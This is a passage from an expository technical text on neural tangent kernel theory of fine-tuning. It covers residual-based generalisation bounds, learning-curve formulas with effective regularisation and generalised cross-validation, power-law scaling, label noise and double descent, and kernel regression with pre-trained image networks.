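- The fine-tuning inputs are linearly independent, which is possible only if n is no larger than the input dimension d.
- Fixed functions of the input produce the labels of both tasks, so there is no label noise.
- Gradient descent continues until the training error is close to zero.

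K is again the infinite-width kernel for random weights. Under these assumptions, pre-training barely changes the kernel, so it can help only by reducing the residual. This is a serious restriction, because real pre-training also changes which inputs the network treats as similar.

Suppose the pre-training task is u·x, the new task is v·x, and pre-training has learned u·x perfectly. The first term is then at most 6‖v − u‖/√n. Compared with starting from zero, pre-training on a similar task lowers this bound, but pre-training on the opposite task (u = −v) doubles it, so it takes four times as many examples to compensate.

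### What a tenfold smaller residual is worth

If pre-training shrinks the residual tenfold in every direction, r0ᵀK⁻¹r0 becomes a hundred times smaller. If that quantity does not otherwise grow with n, the bound's first term reaches the same value with a hundredth of the examples. For a linear residual whose coefficient vector has length 1, the term is at most 6/√n, which is 0.2 at n = 900. When the length is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 at n = 9.

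The saving applies only to the first term, because the second depends on n but not on the residual. Ignoring constants and λmin, the second term is √(log n / n), which is about 0.09 for 900 examples and 0.49 for 9, so the full guarantee is much weaker for the smaller set.

Pre-training is also unlikely to shrink the residual equally in every direction. Suppose the labels have a component of 10 along a direction with eigenvalue 1 and a component of 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. Each contributes 100 to the quadratic form, for a total of 200. If pre-training removes nine tenths of the first component and none of the second, the squared length of the residual falls by 98%, from 101 to 2. The quadratic form only falls to 101, so fine-tuning still needs about half as many examples. A pre-trained model can therefore start fine-tuning with a small error and still have most of the difficult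 part left to learn.

Shachaf and colleagues showed that the direction of v − u matters in ordinary linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. Fine-tuning replaces u with v in the directions that the training inputs span and leaves u unchanged elsewhere, so the test error comes entirely from the part of v − u outside that span. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, the inputs had a variance of 1.5 in 50 directions and 0.3 in the rest. When v − u lay within the 50 high-variance directions, the error fell to zero well before n reached 1,000. When v − u had the same length but lay in the other directions, the error was lower with very few examples, because those directions affect the output less, but it then fell much more slowly.

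The size of the residual can also be misleading when training changes the kernel. The same authors analysed deep linear networks pre-trained from very small balanced weights. If v = 2u, single-layer regression still has a quarter of the squared error it would have had from a zero start. In the limit of infinite depth, one example is enough to learn the task exactly, because the network keeps the pre-trained direction and only has to correct its length. Freezing the first layer, however, limits the network to learning multiples of u·x.

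### Successive corrections from expensive data

Li, Fan and Ying (2021), in *Multi-Level Fine-Tuning*, used residuals to reduce the computation needed to produce training data. They trained networks to approximate numerical solvers for equations from physics, where every training example requires running the solver. For a nonlinear Schrödinger equation, solving on a grid of 320 points took 64 times as long as on a grid of 40. They first trained the network on many coarse-grid solutions and then fine-tuned it on a few fine-grid ones. The second stage had to learn only the residual, the difference between the fine-grid solutions and the network's output after the first stage.

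Their argument treats each stage as ridgeless regression with the infinite-width NTK. The change that a stage makes, and the error that it leaves, depend only on the difference between the stage's target and the function it starts from. The error bound for each stage has the same form as before, with this difference in place of the labels. For two stages with n₁ coarse and n₂ fine examples, they simplified the estimated error to

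(a₂/√n₂) × (b₂ + a₁/√n₁).

Here b₂ is the average difference between the two solvers, a₁/√n₁ is the error left by the coarse stage, and a₁ and a₂ are constants. Fine-tuning reduces both terms in the bracket, so it also corrects errors from the coarse stage. An earlier method trained a separate network for each difference and added their outputs, so the networks' errors also add up.

On the Schrödinger problem, generating 1,024 coarse and 16 fine solutions takes as much computation as generating 32 fine ones. Training on this mixture gave a smaller generalisation gap than training on 128 fine solutions alone, which cuts the computation for generating data by at least 75%. On Burgers' equation, a model of fluid flow, the same mixture did better than 64 fine solutions, which cuts it by at least half. Fine-tuning on Burgers' equation also converged at the fine level in fewer than 500 steps, while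 training a separate network on the difference took about 5,000.

A third problem used four grids, each eight times as expensive as the one before. With the cost of the data held fixed, test error fell with every grid that Li and colleagues added. They used the estimated error to choose the number of examples from each grid:

| Grid | Budget of 32 finest-grid solutions | Budget of 64 | Budget of 128 |
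|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest | 53 | 68 | 86 |
| Second | 51 | 72 | 101 |
| Third | 46 | 76 | 126 |
| Finest | 25 | 53 | 111 |

At the smallest budget, each correction uses fewer examples than the one before. With a larger budget, it is best to use more fine solutions than coarse ones. The coarse stages help most when fine data are scarce, as they are in most fine-tuning.

The experiments support the form of the theory better than its numerical predictions. The error estimate computed from the kernel was too high, so Li and colleagues fitted the constants to a trial run instead. The residual's kernel norm, √(r0ᵀK⁻¹r0), divided by √n₂ tracked the measured gap after fine-tuning more closely than 1/√n₂ alone. In the first stage, however, the norm rose with sample size while the error fell. Li and colleagues also trained the third problem's network with Adam, an optimiser that the kernel theory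 does not cover.

### A random starting function as an error to unlearn

A network with random weights also has a starting function, f0, but it is unrelated to the task. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) shows that training from f0 towards the true function f* gives exactly the same error as training from zero towards f* − f0. A randomly initialised network therefore has to learn both the task and the negative of its random starting function.

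This noise is hard to learn because it is rough. Chen and colleagues measure smoothness relative to the NTK on a scale where a function must reach 1 for its quadratic form to stay bounded as n grows. The starting function of a very wide network reaches only 3/(d + 1), where d is the input dimension, and subtracting it makes even a very smooth target equally rough. The revised bound of Kim and colleagues is limited for the same reason. Its 1/√n rate assumes that y − f0(X) is a fixed, smooth function of the input, which fails for a random f0 of constant scale except in very low dimensions.

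Chen and colleagues proved that the squared error falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)) when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the labels are noisy, even if training stops at the best moment. Their upper bound almost matches this rate. At that rate, halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples in 5 dimensions and 20 times as many in 10. For MNIST images, with 784 pixels, it would take about 10⁷⁹ times as many.

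Mirrored initialisation avoids the problem by subtracting the output of an identical copy of the network, so that the starting output is exactly zero. In simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, the error fell faster with this method than with an ordinary random start. Chen and colleagues also estimated the smoothness of the labelling functions for real images at 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.09 for CIFAR-10. The starting function's smoothness would be below 0.004 on all three, so the theory predicts that a random start should ruin learning. Ordinary networks learn these datasets well from random starts, and Chen and colleagues conclude that NTK theory may not fully explain their performance. That seems right, though the result is about rates for very large n, and a starting function with small outputs may do little harm at realistic sample sizes.

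In fine-tuning, by contrast, subtracting f0 usually removes part of the task. A new, randomly initialised output layer brings back some of the noise. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues' RoBERTa did worse on film reviews with a new output layer than with the "It was" prompt. Their comparison can't isolate the effect, because the prompt also lets the network use what it learned in pre-training about the words "great" and "terrible".

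### How far an upper bound describes the real gap

The real gap can be far smaller than an upper bound on it. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and the target is linear with a coefficient vector of length 1, the labels are typically about 0.03 in size, and a model that always outputs zero has an average absolute error of about 0.025. With 32 training examples, K is close to half the identity matrix, so the first term of the bound of Arora and colleagues is about 0.06. The second term is about 0.33, ignoring its constant and λmin. The bound is thus more than ten times the error of the model that always outputs zero.

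The bound also gives the wrong dependence on n in this example. Doubling n from 32 to 64 leaves the first term almost unchanged and lowers the second by about a quarter, but the kernel predictor's test error barely changes, because 64 examples still cover only a small part of a 1,000-dimensional space. In other problems the error falls much faster than 1/√n, as it did in the linear regression simulation when the difference lay in the 50 high-variance directions.

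A loose bound may still rank tasks correctly. Shachaf and colleagues did not expect their bounds to be numerically accurate, so they tested whether the bounds rose and fell with the real error. They pre-trained linear models to distinguish one pair of handwritten digits and fine-tuned them on another pair. Across 20 such transfers, their linear-regression bound accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy with 10 fine-tuning examples, 89% with 15 and 69% with 30. The squared distance between the two tasks' weights accounted for 69% with 10 examples and 62% with 30. These results are good evidence that the direction of the residual matters in linear models, but the experiment did not test the bound for neural networks.

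Shachaf and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem for fine-tuned networks has no matching lower bound. It can show that a small residual is sufficient for a small gap, but not that a large residual causes a large one or how much the gap will shrink if one labels another 32 reviews. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, describe newer work on kernel regression that bounds the error from above and below at the same rate, for any strength of regularisation. Applying those results also requires knowing how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay and how the target is spread across its eigenvectors.

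## How test error and the generalisation gap depend on sample size

For kernel regression, theorists can calculate a typical test error, averaged over random draws of the n training examples, instead of bounding the worst case. This average is roughly what someone wants to know before deciding whether to label 32 reviews or 64. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derived a formula for it from the kernel's eigenvalues and the target function. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) extended the formula to include label noise. The notation below mostly follows *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022), which connected the formula to a much older method for estimating test error from training data.

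### Strong directions, weak directions and κ

Suppose the residual y − f0(x) equals β·g(x) plus noise, where g(x) is the gradient at the pre-trained weights, β is an unknown change in the weights, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ².

Across the inputs the source could produce, gradients are larger along some directions in weight space than along others. Let S be the average of the p × p matrix g(x)g(x)ᵀ over those inputs. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are these directions, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the mean square of g(x) along vᵢ. The part of the residual along vᵢ has a mean square, or power, of λᵢ(β·vᵢ)². Without noise, these powers add up to the squared error of the pre-trained model.

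The λᵢ describe the whole source, but the n × n table K is computed only from the training set, so its eigenvalues divided by n are estimates of the λᵢ. These estimates can be very poor for small eigenvalues. If 1,000 directions have equal eigenvalues and there are 50 examples, the total of those 1,000 eigenvalues is spread over only 50 estimates, so each estimate is on average 20 times too large.

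From here on, the ridge δ applies to the average squared error instead of the sum, so it corresponds to nδ in the earlier formula with (K + δI)⁻¹. The effective regularisation κ is the positive solution of

1 = δ/κ + (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢ/(κ + λᵢ).

Canatar and colleagues showed that, averaged over training sets, kernel regression learns a fraction λᵢ/(κ + λᵢ) of the residual's component along vᵢ. This fraction is 91% when λᵢ is ten times κ, 50% when they are equal, and 9% when λᵢ is a tenth of κ. So κ acts as a soft threshold, and the regression learns nearly all of the component along directions with eigenvalues well above κ but very little along those with eigenvalues well below it.

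The equation for κ is easiest to read without a ridge. As long as n is smaller than the number of directions, the first term vanishes as δ tends to zero, which leaves

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(κ + λᵢ).

The learned fractions sum to the number of examples, n. Each new example therefore raises the sum by one, and the kernel's eigenvalues determine how that increase is divided among the directions. The fractions can all increase only if κ decreases, so κ falls as n grows.

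With a ridge, the term δ/κ takes up part of the total, so the fractions add up to less than n. Wei and colleagues show that κ lies between δ and δ plus 1/n times the sum of the eigenvalues, so it falls towards δ as n grows. With unlimited data, ridge regression would learn a fraction λᵢ/(δ + λᵢ) of each component. With only n examples, it learns on average as if it had unlimited data and a stronger ridge, κ.

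### The test-error formula

The typical test error is approximately

(∂κ/∂δ) · [ κ² Σᵢ λᵢ(β·vᵢ)²/(κ + λᵢ)² + σ² ],

where ∂κ/∂δ is the rate at which κ rises with the ridge. Differentiating the equation for κ gives

∂κ/∂δ = 1 / (1 − (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢ²/(κ + λᵢ)²).

Each term in the first sum is the power along one direction multiplied by the square of the unlearned fraction κ/(κ + λᵢ). The expression in square brackets is therefore the error of predictions averaged over many training sets, plus the noise in the test labels. Predictions from a single training set have a larger error because they also depend on which examples the set contains. The factor ∂κ/∂δ, which is at least 1, accounts for this extra error. It also multiplies the noise, because training fits some of the noise in the training labels, which adds error to predictions on new inputs.

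Wei and colleagues derive the noise term from the noiseless formula by adding one more direction to the features. They let its eigenvalue shrink to zero and its coefficient grow so that its power stays at σ². Because the eigenvalue is below κ, the model never learns this direction, and all of its power remains in the bracket. Noise and extremely fine detail in the target therefore have the same effect on the learning curve, so no one can tell from the curve alone whether the labels contain mistakes or follow a rule too intricate for the kernel.

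(Canatar and colleagues measure test error against the noise-free function, which makes it smaller by σ². The version above uses test labels as noisy as the training labels, as the definition of the generalisation gap requires.)

Without noise, the test error given by the formula is proportional to the squared coefficients of the residual. If pre-training makes the residual ten times smaller in every direction, test error falls by a factor of 100 at every sample size and the shape of the curve stays the same. The shape depends on how the residual's power (its squared coefficients) is distributed across directions. Canatar and colleagues proved that, of two targets with the same total power, the one with more power in the top k directions for every k has the lower error at every n. They call this property task-model alignment. The result compares two targets under the same kernel, or more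 precisely the same set of eigenvalues. Comparing two kernels on one target also requires knowing how their eigenvalues differ, which makes the effect of pre-training harder to judge.

The original derivations are not rigorous. Bordelon and colleagues calculated how the solution changes when the training set gains one example. The exact update contains a ratio of two random quantities, and they averaged the numerator and denominator separately. They then treated n as continuous, which gave a differential equation they could solve. They got the same answer from the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. Wei and colleagues proved the result for any ridge above zero, assuming that a standard law of random matrix theory holds for the features. Mathematicians have proved this law for features that are linear mixtures of independent variables, including Gaussian ones,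 and expect it to hold more widely, but nobody has proved it for the gradients of a pre-trained network.

### A thousand directions

This example uses a kernel with 1,000 directions, no ridge and no noise. The target has total power 1, so always predicting zero gives a test error of 1.

If all the eigenvalues are equal, every direction has the same learned fraction, n/1000. The test error is the square of the unlearned fraction, (1 − n/1000)², multiplied by the factor ∂κ/∂δ, which is 1/(1 − n/1000), so it equals 1 − n/1000. Labelling 64 examples instead of 32 lowers the error from 0.968 to 0.936. This is why the error hardly moved in the earlier example of a linear target in 1,000 dimensions.

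Now suppose ten of the directions share half the total eigenvalue mass equally, and the other 990 share the rest equally. Each strong direction then has an eigenvalue 99 times that of a weak one.

| n | Test error, equal eigenvalues | Test error, target in the ten strong directions | Test error, target in the 990 weak directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
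| 200 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.85 |

With 50 examples, the strong directions reach a learned fraction of 81% each and account for about 8 of the 50 units. The other 42 are spread over the weak directions, which reach 4% each. This allocation works very well when the target lies in the strong directions, and going from 50 to 100 examples then cuts the error by a factor of four. The number of parameters is the same in every column.

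In the last column, the kernel is poorly suited to the task. With 50 examples, the predictor does worse than one that always outputs zero. The strong directions contain no signal, but in a small sample they correlate with the labels by chance, and regression without a ridge penalty fits these correlations. The columns for strong and weak targets have identical eigenvalues, so no theory based on eigenvalues alone could explain why one test error is 0.042 and the other is 1.10.

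### From test error to the gap

Calculating the gap also requires the training error, for which the theory gives a simple result. The derivation follows Wei and colleagues and leaves out noise, because an extra direction can represent it.

Let Ŝ be the average of ggᵀ over the n training examples, the sample version of S. Ridge regression produces a weight change that differs from β by δ(Ŝ + δI)⁻¹β. The training error is the mean square of this difference along the training gradients:

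training error = δ² βᵀ(Ŝ + δI)⁻¹ Ŝ (Ŝ + δI)⁻¹β.

The expression after δ² is the derivative, with respect to δ, of the quantity A = βᵀδ(Ŝ + δI)⁻¹β. The random matrix law allows one to replace Ŝ with S if one also replaces δ with κ:

δ(Ŝ + δI)⁻¹ ≈ κ(S + κI)⁻¹.

Therefore A is approximately Σᵢ κ(β·vᵢ)²/(κ + λᵢ), and its derivative with respect to δ is

(∂κ/∂δ) Σᵢ λᵢ(β·vᵢ)²/(κ + λᵢ)².

This is the test-error formula without the factor κ². Multiplying it by δ² gives the training error, and so

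training error ≈ (δ/κ)² × test error,

generalisation gap ≈ test error × (1 − (δ/κ)²).

For a given kernel, ridge and sample size, the generalisation gap is the same fraction of test error whatever the target, even though a hard task has a larger test error than an easy one.

The definition of κ implies that δ/κ is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the learned fractions to n. If the fractions add up to 4 on 32 film reviews, δ/κ is 7/8 and the gap is 23% of the test error. If they add up to 32, as they do without a ridge, the gap is the whole test error. When the sum is much smaller than n, the gap as a share of the test error is about twice the sum divided by n. Classical statistics has a similar rule with the number of parameters in place of the sum. The sum measures how many directions the model learns from the data, which can't exceed 32 for 32 examples, however large p is.

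### Generalised cross-validation

The formula for test error requires the true eigenvalues and the true target, and nobody has these before labelling a great deal of data. (Wei and colleagues call it the omniscient estimate.) The relation between the two errors is more practical, because both training error and κ can come from the training set. If μ₁, …, μₙ are the eigenvalues of K divided by n, then the random matrix law also implies

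δ/κ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ δ/(δ + μᵢ).

Dividing the training error by the square of this average gives an estimate of the test error. Craven and Wahba published this estimator in 1978 as generalised cross-validation, and researchers connected it with random matrices much later.

Generalised cross-validation takes its name from leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one example, trains on the rest, tests on the missing one and repeats this for every example. With ridge regression, the retraining is unnecessary, because each example's error after training on the full set equals its left-out error multiplied by a known fraction that depends only on K and the ridge. Generalised cross-validation uses the average fraction for all the examples. The ratio δ/κ is therefore the proportion of an example's left-out error that remains when the example is added to the training set.

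We can check this with the two film reviews from before. Their kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the ridge in the earlier, summed form is 0.5. Training leaves a quarter of the residual along (1, 1) and half along (1, −1), an average of 3/8. For the residual (1, 1), the training error is 1/16, and dividing by (3/8)² gives 4/9. Direct calculation gives the same value, because a model trained on the first review alone predicts a correction of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 for the second, where the required correction is 1, and the squared error is (2/3)² = 4/9. For the residual (1, −1), both methods give 16/9. The match is exact because the two reviews have equal shares, and in a larger set it would be approximate.

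Fine-tuning in the kernel regime usually runs without a ridge, and then the estimate becomes zero divided by zero. Its limit is still well defined:

test error ≈ n · r0ᵀK⁻²r0 / (trace of K⁻¹)²,

where r0 is again the vector of training residuals before fine-tuning. For the residual (1, 1) this gives 0.25, which is again the left-out error: without a ridge, one review predicts a correction of 0.5 for the other. A model with zero training error can thus still yield an estimate of its test error, because the estimate depends on how large the coefficients K⁻¹r0 had to be.

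Wei and colleagues proved that, for a fixed ridge, the error of generalised cross-validation shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Their bound requires only that the labels have a finite mean square and, unlike bounds based on the distance the weights move, does not limit the length of β. But it grows as 1/δ as the ridge shrinks, so it does not cover the ridgeless case. At n = 32, the 1/√n term alone is about 0.18 before constants, and the estimate for a single small training set can be well off. Wei and colleagues also tested the method on pre-trained image networks, where the assumptions are less certain to hold.

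### Power laws and the scaling exponent

Real kernels have neither equal eigenvalues nor two neat groups of them. A common approximation is that the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank and the squared coefficients of the target do too:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−1−γ) and (β·vᵢ)² ∝ i^(−a), with γ > 0 and a < 1.

Here γ measures how fast the eigenvalues decay. A larger a means that the target is more concentrated in the directions with large eigenvalues. a can also be negative, in which case the coefficients grow with rank. The total power is finite as long as γ + a is positive.

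Without noise or a ridge, the learned fractions add up to n. They are close to 1 for directions with eigenvalues above κ and fall towards 0 below it, so roughly the first n directions must have eigenvalues above κ. This makes κ comparable to the nth eigenvalue, so κ falls as n^(−1−γ).

The directions beyond rank n are mostly unlearned. Their power is the sum of i^(−1−γ−a) over all i > n, which is of order n^(−(γ+a)). In the first n directions, what remains is about κ²(β·vᵢ)²/λᵢ each. Adding these up gives

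n^(−2−2γ) × n^(2+γ−a) = n^(−(γ+a)),

the same order again. The factor ∂κ/∂δ settles at a constant, 1 + γ, and does not affect the rate. The learning curve is therefore

test error ∝ n^(−α), with scaling exponent α = γ + a.

This is also the noiseless rate at the best possible ridge, which Wei and colleagues take from work by Cui and others in 2021. Bordelon and colleagues derived the ridgeless version, in which α can't exceed 2(1 + γ) however well the target aligns with the kernel, because each direction's error eventually falls only as κ². This cap never applies when a is below 1. They also found that a ridge can slow learning. If the ridge's summed form stays fixed while n grows, κ can fall no faster than 1/n, which divides the exponent by 1 + γ, halving it when γ = 1.

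The exponent α determines how much labelling another 32 reviews would reduce the test error. Doubling n multiplies the test error by 2^(−α), so the error halves if α = 1, falls by 29% if α = 0.5 and falls by 7% if α = 0.1.

It also determines how valuable a small residual is. A tenfold smaller residual lowers the whole curve by a factor of 100, so fine-tuning reaches a given error with 100^(1/α) times fewer examples. For α = 1 that is a hundredfold saving, as in the upper bound for fine-tuned networks. For α = 0.5 it is ten-thousandfold. When extra data helps little, a good starting point is worth far more data. (Both figures assume that the power law already holds at the smaller sample size, and with only a few examples it may not.)

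The power law also explains how bounds based on distance can move in the wrong direction as the sample grows. The first term of Arora and colleagues' bound, like that of its fine-tuned version, depends on r0ᵀK⁻¹r0/n. Wei and colleagues show that, under the power law, r0ᵀK⁻¹r0 grows as n^(1−a), so the first term changes as n^(−a/2). This term stays constant if a = 0 and rises with n if a is negative. The real error falls in both cases, provided that γ + a is positive. The bound still holds, but someone relying on it would conclude that more data was useless or harmful.

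### What label noise does to the curve

With noisy labels, the test error cannot fall below σ². In the ridgeless case with power-law eigenvalues, it levels off above this floor as the sample size grows, because the factor ∂κ/∂δ multiplies the noise by 1 + γ in the limit. With γ = 0.5, for example, the test error approaches 1.5σ².

A suitable ridge removes this excess. Suppose that the ridge is strong enough for only the first m directions to lie above κ. Their unlearned counterparts leave an error of order m^(−α), and fitting noise in m directions out of n examples adds an error of order σ²m/n. A larger m reduces the first and increases the second. The two balance when m grows as n^(1/(1+α)), and the error above the floor then falls as

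n^(−α/(1+α)).

With noise, an exponent of 1 becomes 1/2, and an exponent of 0.5 becomes 1/3. Noise doubles the factor by which the number of examples must grow to halve the error above the floor, from two to four for α = 1 and from four to eight for α = 0.5. This slower rate begins only once the error has fallen to about the level of the noise, so the noiseless exponent may apply throughout on a small, carefully labelled set.

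Noise can also make additional data harmful. The earlier kernel with 1,000 equal directions is an example if we add noise with a variance of 0.1, a tenth of the target's power. For this model, Canatar and colleagues found that the best ridge in the summed form equals the noise variance at every sample size.

| n | Test error, no ridge | Test error, best ridge | Training error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
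| 200 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 990 | 10.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Without a ridge, the test error falls until about 680 examples and then rises. It returns to 1.10, the error from predicting zero, at 900 examples and is infinite at 1,000. With 1,000 examples, exactly one set of weights fits every label, and it reproduces all the noise using directions that the sample barely covers. Beyond 1,000, an exact fit is no longer possible, the noise starts to average out, and the error falls again. This peak is a form of double descent. Canatar and colleagues split the error into the part due to the average predictor and the part due to variation between training sets, and found that the variation alone causes the peak.

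With the best ridge, there is no peak. The gap shrinks from 0.91 at 200 examples to 0.02 at 10,000, as training error rises towards the noise level and test error falls towards it. The rise in training error is a good sign here. By the formula of Canatar and colleagues, a summed ridge of 0.1 would prevent the peak for noise variances up to about 0.57.

Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples keeps n far below p, so it does not reach this peak. Smaller peaks can appear earlier, when n matches the size of a group of strong directions, but the weaker directions tend to suppress them by acting as an added ridge. In the kernel with ten strong directions and 990 weak ones, the formula multiplies the noise by only 1.2 to 1.3 for all n between 10 and 200, with no peak near n = 10. Canatar and colleagues found that steeply decaying eigenvalues make peaks more likely because they leave less weight in the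 tail.

The kernel can't express any part of the target that lies in directions with zero eigenvalues, and that part acts as noise on the rest of the target, as label errors do. In one simulation, the target depended on 960 inputs but the kernel could use only 800 of them, and the learning curve had a peak even though every label was correct. In fine-tuning, distinctions that aren't reflected in the pre-trained gradients would have the same effect.

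### Tests on kernels, wide networks and handwritten digits

Bordelon and colleagues first tested the formula on regression with the infinite-width NTK, using inputs spread evenly over a sphere. For such inputs the directions are grouped by degree (linear, quadratic, cubic and so on), with about dᵏ/k! functions of degree k in d dimensions. Functions in a group share one eigenvalue, so the kernel should learn them together, and only once n is comparable to the group's size. The measured errors followed the predicted curve for each group. With a Gaussian kernel in 20 dimensions and a small ridge, test error dropped sharply near 20 examples and again near 210, the sizes of the linear and quadratic groups. A larger ridge made these drops more gradual.

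Bordelon and colleagues then trained real networks by stochastic gradient descent, including a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and a four-layer network with 500 units per layer. Test errors, averaged over 25 runs, matched the theoretical curves. The four-layer network learned a quadratic target only after about 200 examples and made no progress on a target of degree four over the range of sample sizes they tried. A third network, with 8,000 hidden units, was trained to imitate another randomly initialised network, a target that mixes many degrees. The formula fitted those results too.

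Handwritten digits are a harder test because their gradients are not Gaussian. The researchers computed the eigenvalues and target coefficients of a three-layer NTK on 8,000 MNIST images, then used them to predict the error after training on part of that set. Kernel regression and a trained network both matched the prediction. Canatar and colleagues got similar agreement with a two-layer NTK on two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues for the two tasks were nearly the same, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s because more of that target lay in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. They found the same pattern with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

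These experiments strongly support the formula as a description of kernel regression, but they were not forecasts, because the target coefficients came from the labels of all 8,000 images, including the test images. Someone with 32 labelled reviews doesn't have this information and must either use generalised cross-validation or extrapolate a power law from smaller samples.

The formula predicts an average over training sets. Canatar and colleagues report that it described average learning curves well even for a handful of examples, but that results varied considerably from one small training set to another. A single fine-tuning run on 32 reviews can therefore give a result far from the prediction even if the theory is exactly right. This is a good reason to average over several randomly drawn training sets, as Gao and colleagues did.

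The theory's clearest failure was on networks with 50,000 hidden units learning a linear function of 25 inputs. They followed the theory up to a certain sample size and then departed from it, which Canatar and colleagues attribute to finite width. Networks can also do better than the theory predicts. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found that networks far outperformed their own NTKs beyond about 1,000 examples on some synthetic targets, though on CIFAR-10 the two performed similarly up to about 10,000.

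## What pre-training changes in the kernel

The learning-curve formulas apply to any fixed kernel, including one from a pre-trained network. Pre-training can lower the curve by shrinking the residual or by producing a kernel that suits the new task better. With the infinite-width NTK, it can only shrink the residual, because training never changes that kernel. This is a serious objection to using NTK theory for fine-tuning, since networks are usually pre-trained to give them better features.

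### Why the infinite-width NTK cannot transfer features

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called the lack of feature learning in the kernel regime "a fatal weakness of the NTK theory" as a model of practical networks. When a network sums m hidden units and divides by √m, training moves each activation by only about 1/√m, although these movements together are enough to fit the labels. The hidden layer's similarity between two inputs is an average over the units, so it also changes only by order 1/√m. As the width grows, this change vanishes and the similarities stay at the values set by the random initialisation.

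If someone pre-trains such a network and then trains a new output layer on the frozen hidden features, the result depends only on the similarities between inputs. Pre-training has not changed these similarities, so random features would have done equally well. Yang and Hu prove that neither fine-tuning every layer nor replacing the old output layer with a new deep network helps.

Transfer remains possible if the network keeps its output layer, because f0 then carries over and the residual may be smaller. This kind of transfer is weak, according to a discussion of *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If two tasks both involve recognising eyes, pre-training on one helps with the other only if eyes affect the output in the same way in both. Flipping the sign of the new labels makes pre-training harmful. This agrees with the fine-tuning bound of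 Shachaf and colleagues.

Yang and Hu measured this weaker transfer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They pre-trained the network to find starting weights that would work well after a few gradient steps on a handful of examples. They then gave it one example of each of five characters and tested it on new drawings of them. A network with a single hidden layer of only eight linear units classified 64.5% correctly, compared with 41.7% for the kernel limit of the same kind of network and 20% for guessing.

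*Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) disputes that missing feature learning explains the poor performance of infinite-width kernels. An infinitely wide network has infinitely many frozen features, and Sernau argues that training can select the useful ones instead of creating them. In the paper's experiments, NTKs did worse than finite networks even when the finite networks could not learn features either. A new infinite-width limit modelled on the optimiser Adam removed the difference. But this argument concerns learning a single task. If pre-training leaves the kernel unchanged, fine-tuning has to select the useful features again from its own few examples.

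### Taking the kernel after pre-training

Yang and Hu's theorem assumes that the network stays in the kernel regime during both pre-training and fine-tuning. The kernel theory of fine-tuning needs this only during fine-tuning. One can pre-train a finite network in the ordinary way, with no limit on how much its features change, and then do kernel regression with the empirical NTK at the resulting weights θ0.

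Maddox, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks*, adapted trained networks to new tasks in this way. Because the kernel does not depend on the new labels, the same kernel can be used for every later task. Learning a regression task means solving one linear system, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Computing the predictions and their uncertainties took less than five minutes on one graphics processor for networks with about 800,000 parameters and up to 100,000 examples. Maddox and colleagues found the method competitive with fine-tuning on image classification and regression.

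A comment under the LessWrong post objects that these results don't show that an NTK can transfer anything, since ordinary gradient descent had already learned the features. This objection is correct. The empirical NTK reflects what pre-training learned, but the theory takes this kernel as given. It can predict how many examples a task requires with that kernel, but it can't explain why pre-training produced a kernel for which few examples are enough.

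### Kernel regression with pre-trained image networks

Wei and colleagues made the first thorough test of the learning-curve theory on kernels from pre-trained networks. They used four ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, all pre-trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 (species of flower) and Food-101 (dishes).

They gave each network a new output layer with random weights and fitted the kernel directly to the labels, so f0 contributed nothing and any benefit from pre-training had to come through the kernel. By contrast, in the theorem by Shachaf and colleagues, the kernel stays the same and the whole benefit comes through the residual.

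The random output layer also justified using one kernel for all the classes, so each task became a separate regression for each class. The calculations were still large. For Food-101, the kernel matrix had 75,750 rows and columns, and the gradients used to compute it had 44 million entries per image.

| Task and network | New output layer only | Kernel regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
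| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

These figures are the shares of test images that each method misclassified. The first column comes from linear regression on the activations of the final hidden layer. Those activations are the gradients with respect to the new output weights, so the full kernel is this regression's kernel plus a contribution from every earlier layer. On CIFAR-100, adding those contributions removes 14.9 of the 18 percentage points between last-layer regression and fine-tuning. On the other tasks, it removes between two thirds and three quarters of the difference.

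On CIFAR-10, kernel regression still makes over 50% more errors than fine-tuning. Some of this gap may be due to features that change during fine-tuning, but the two methods also used different losses and training procedures, so we can't determine the cause from the table.

### Predicting test error without test data

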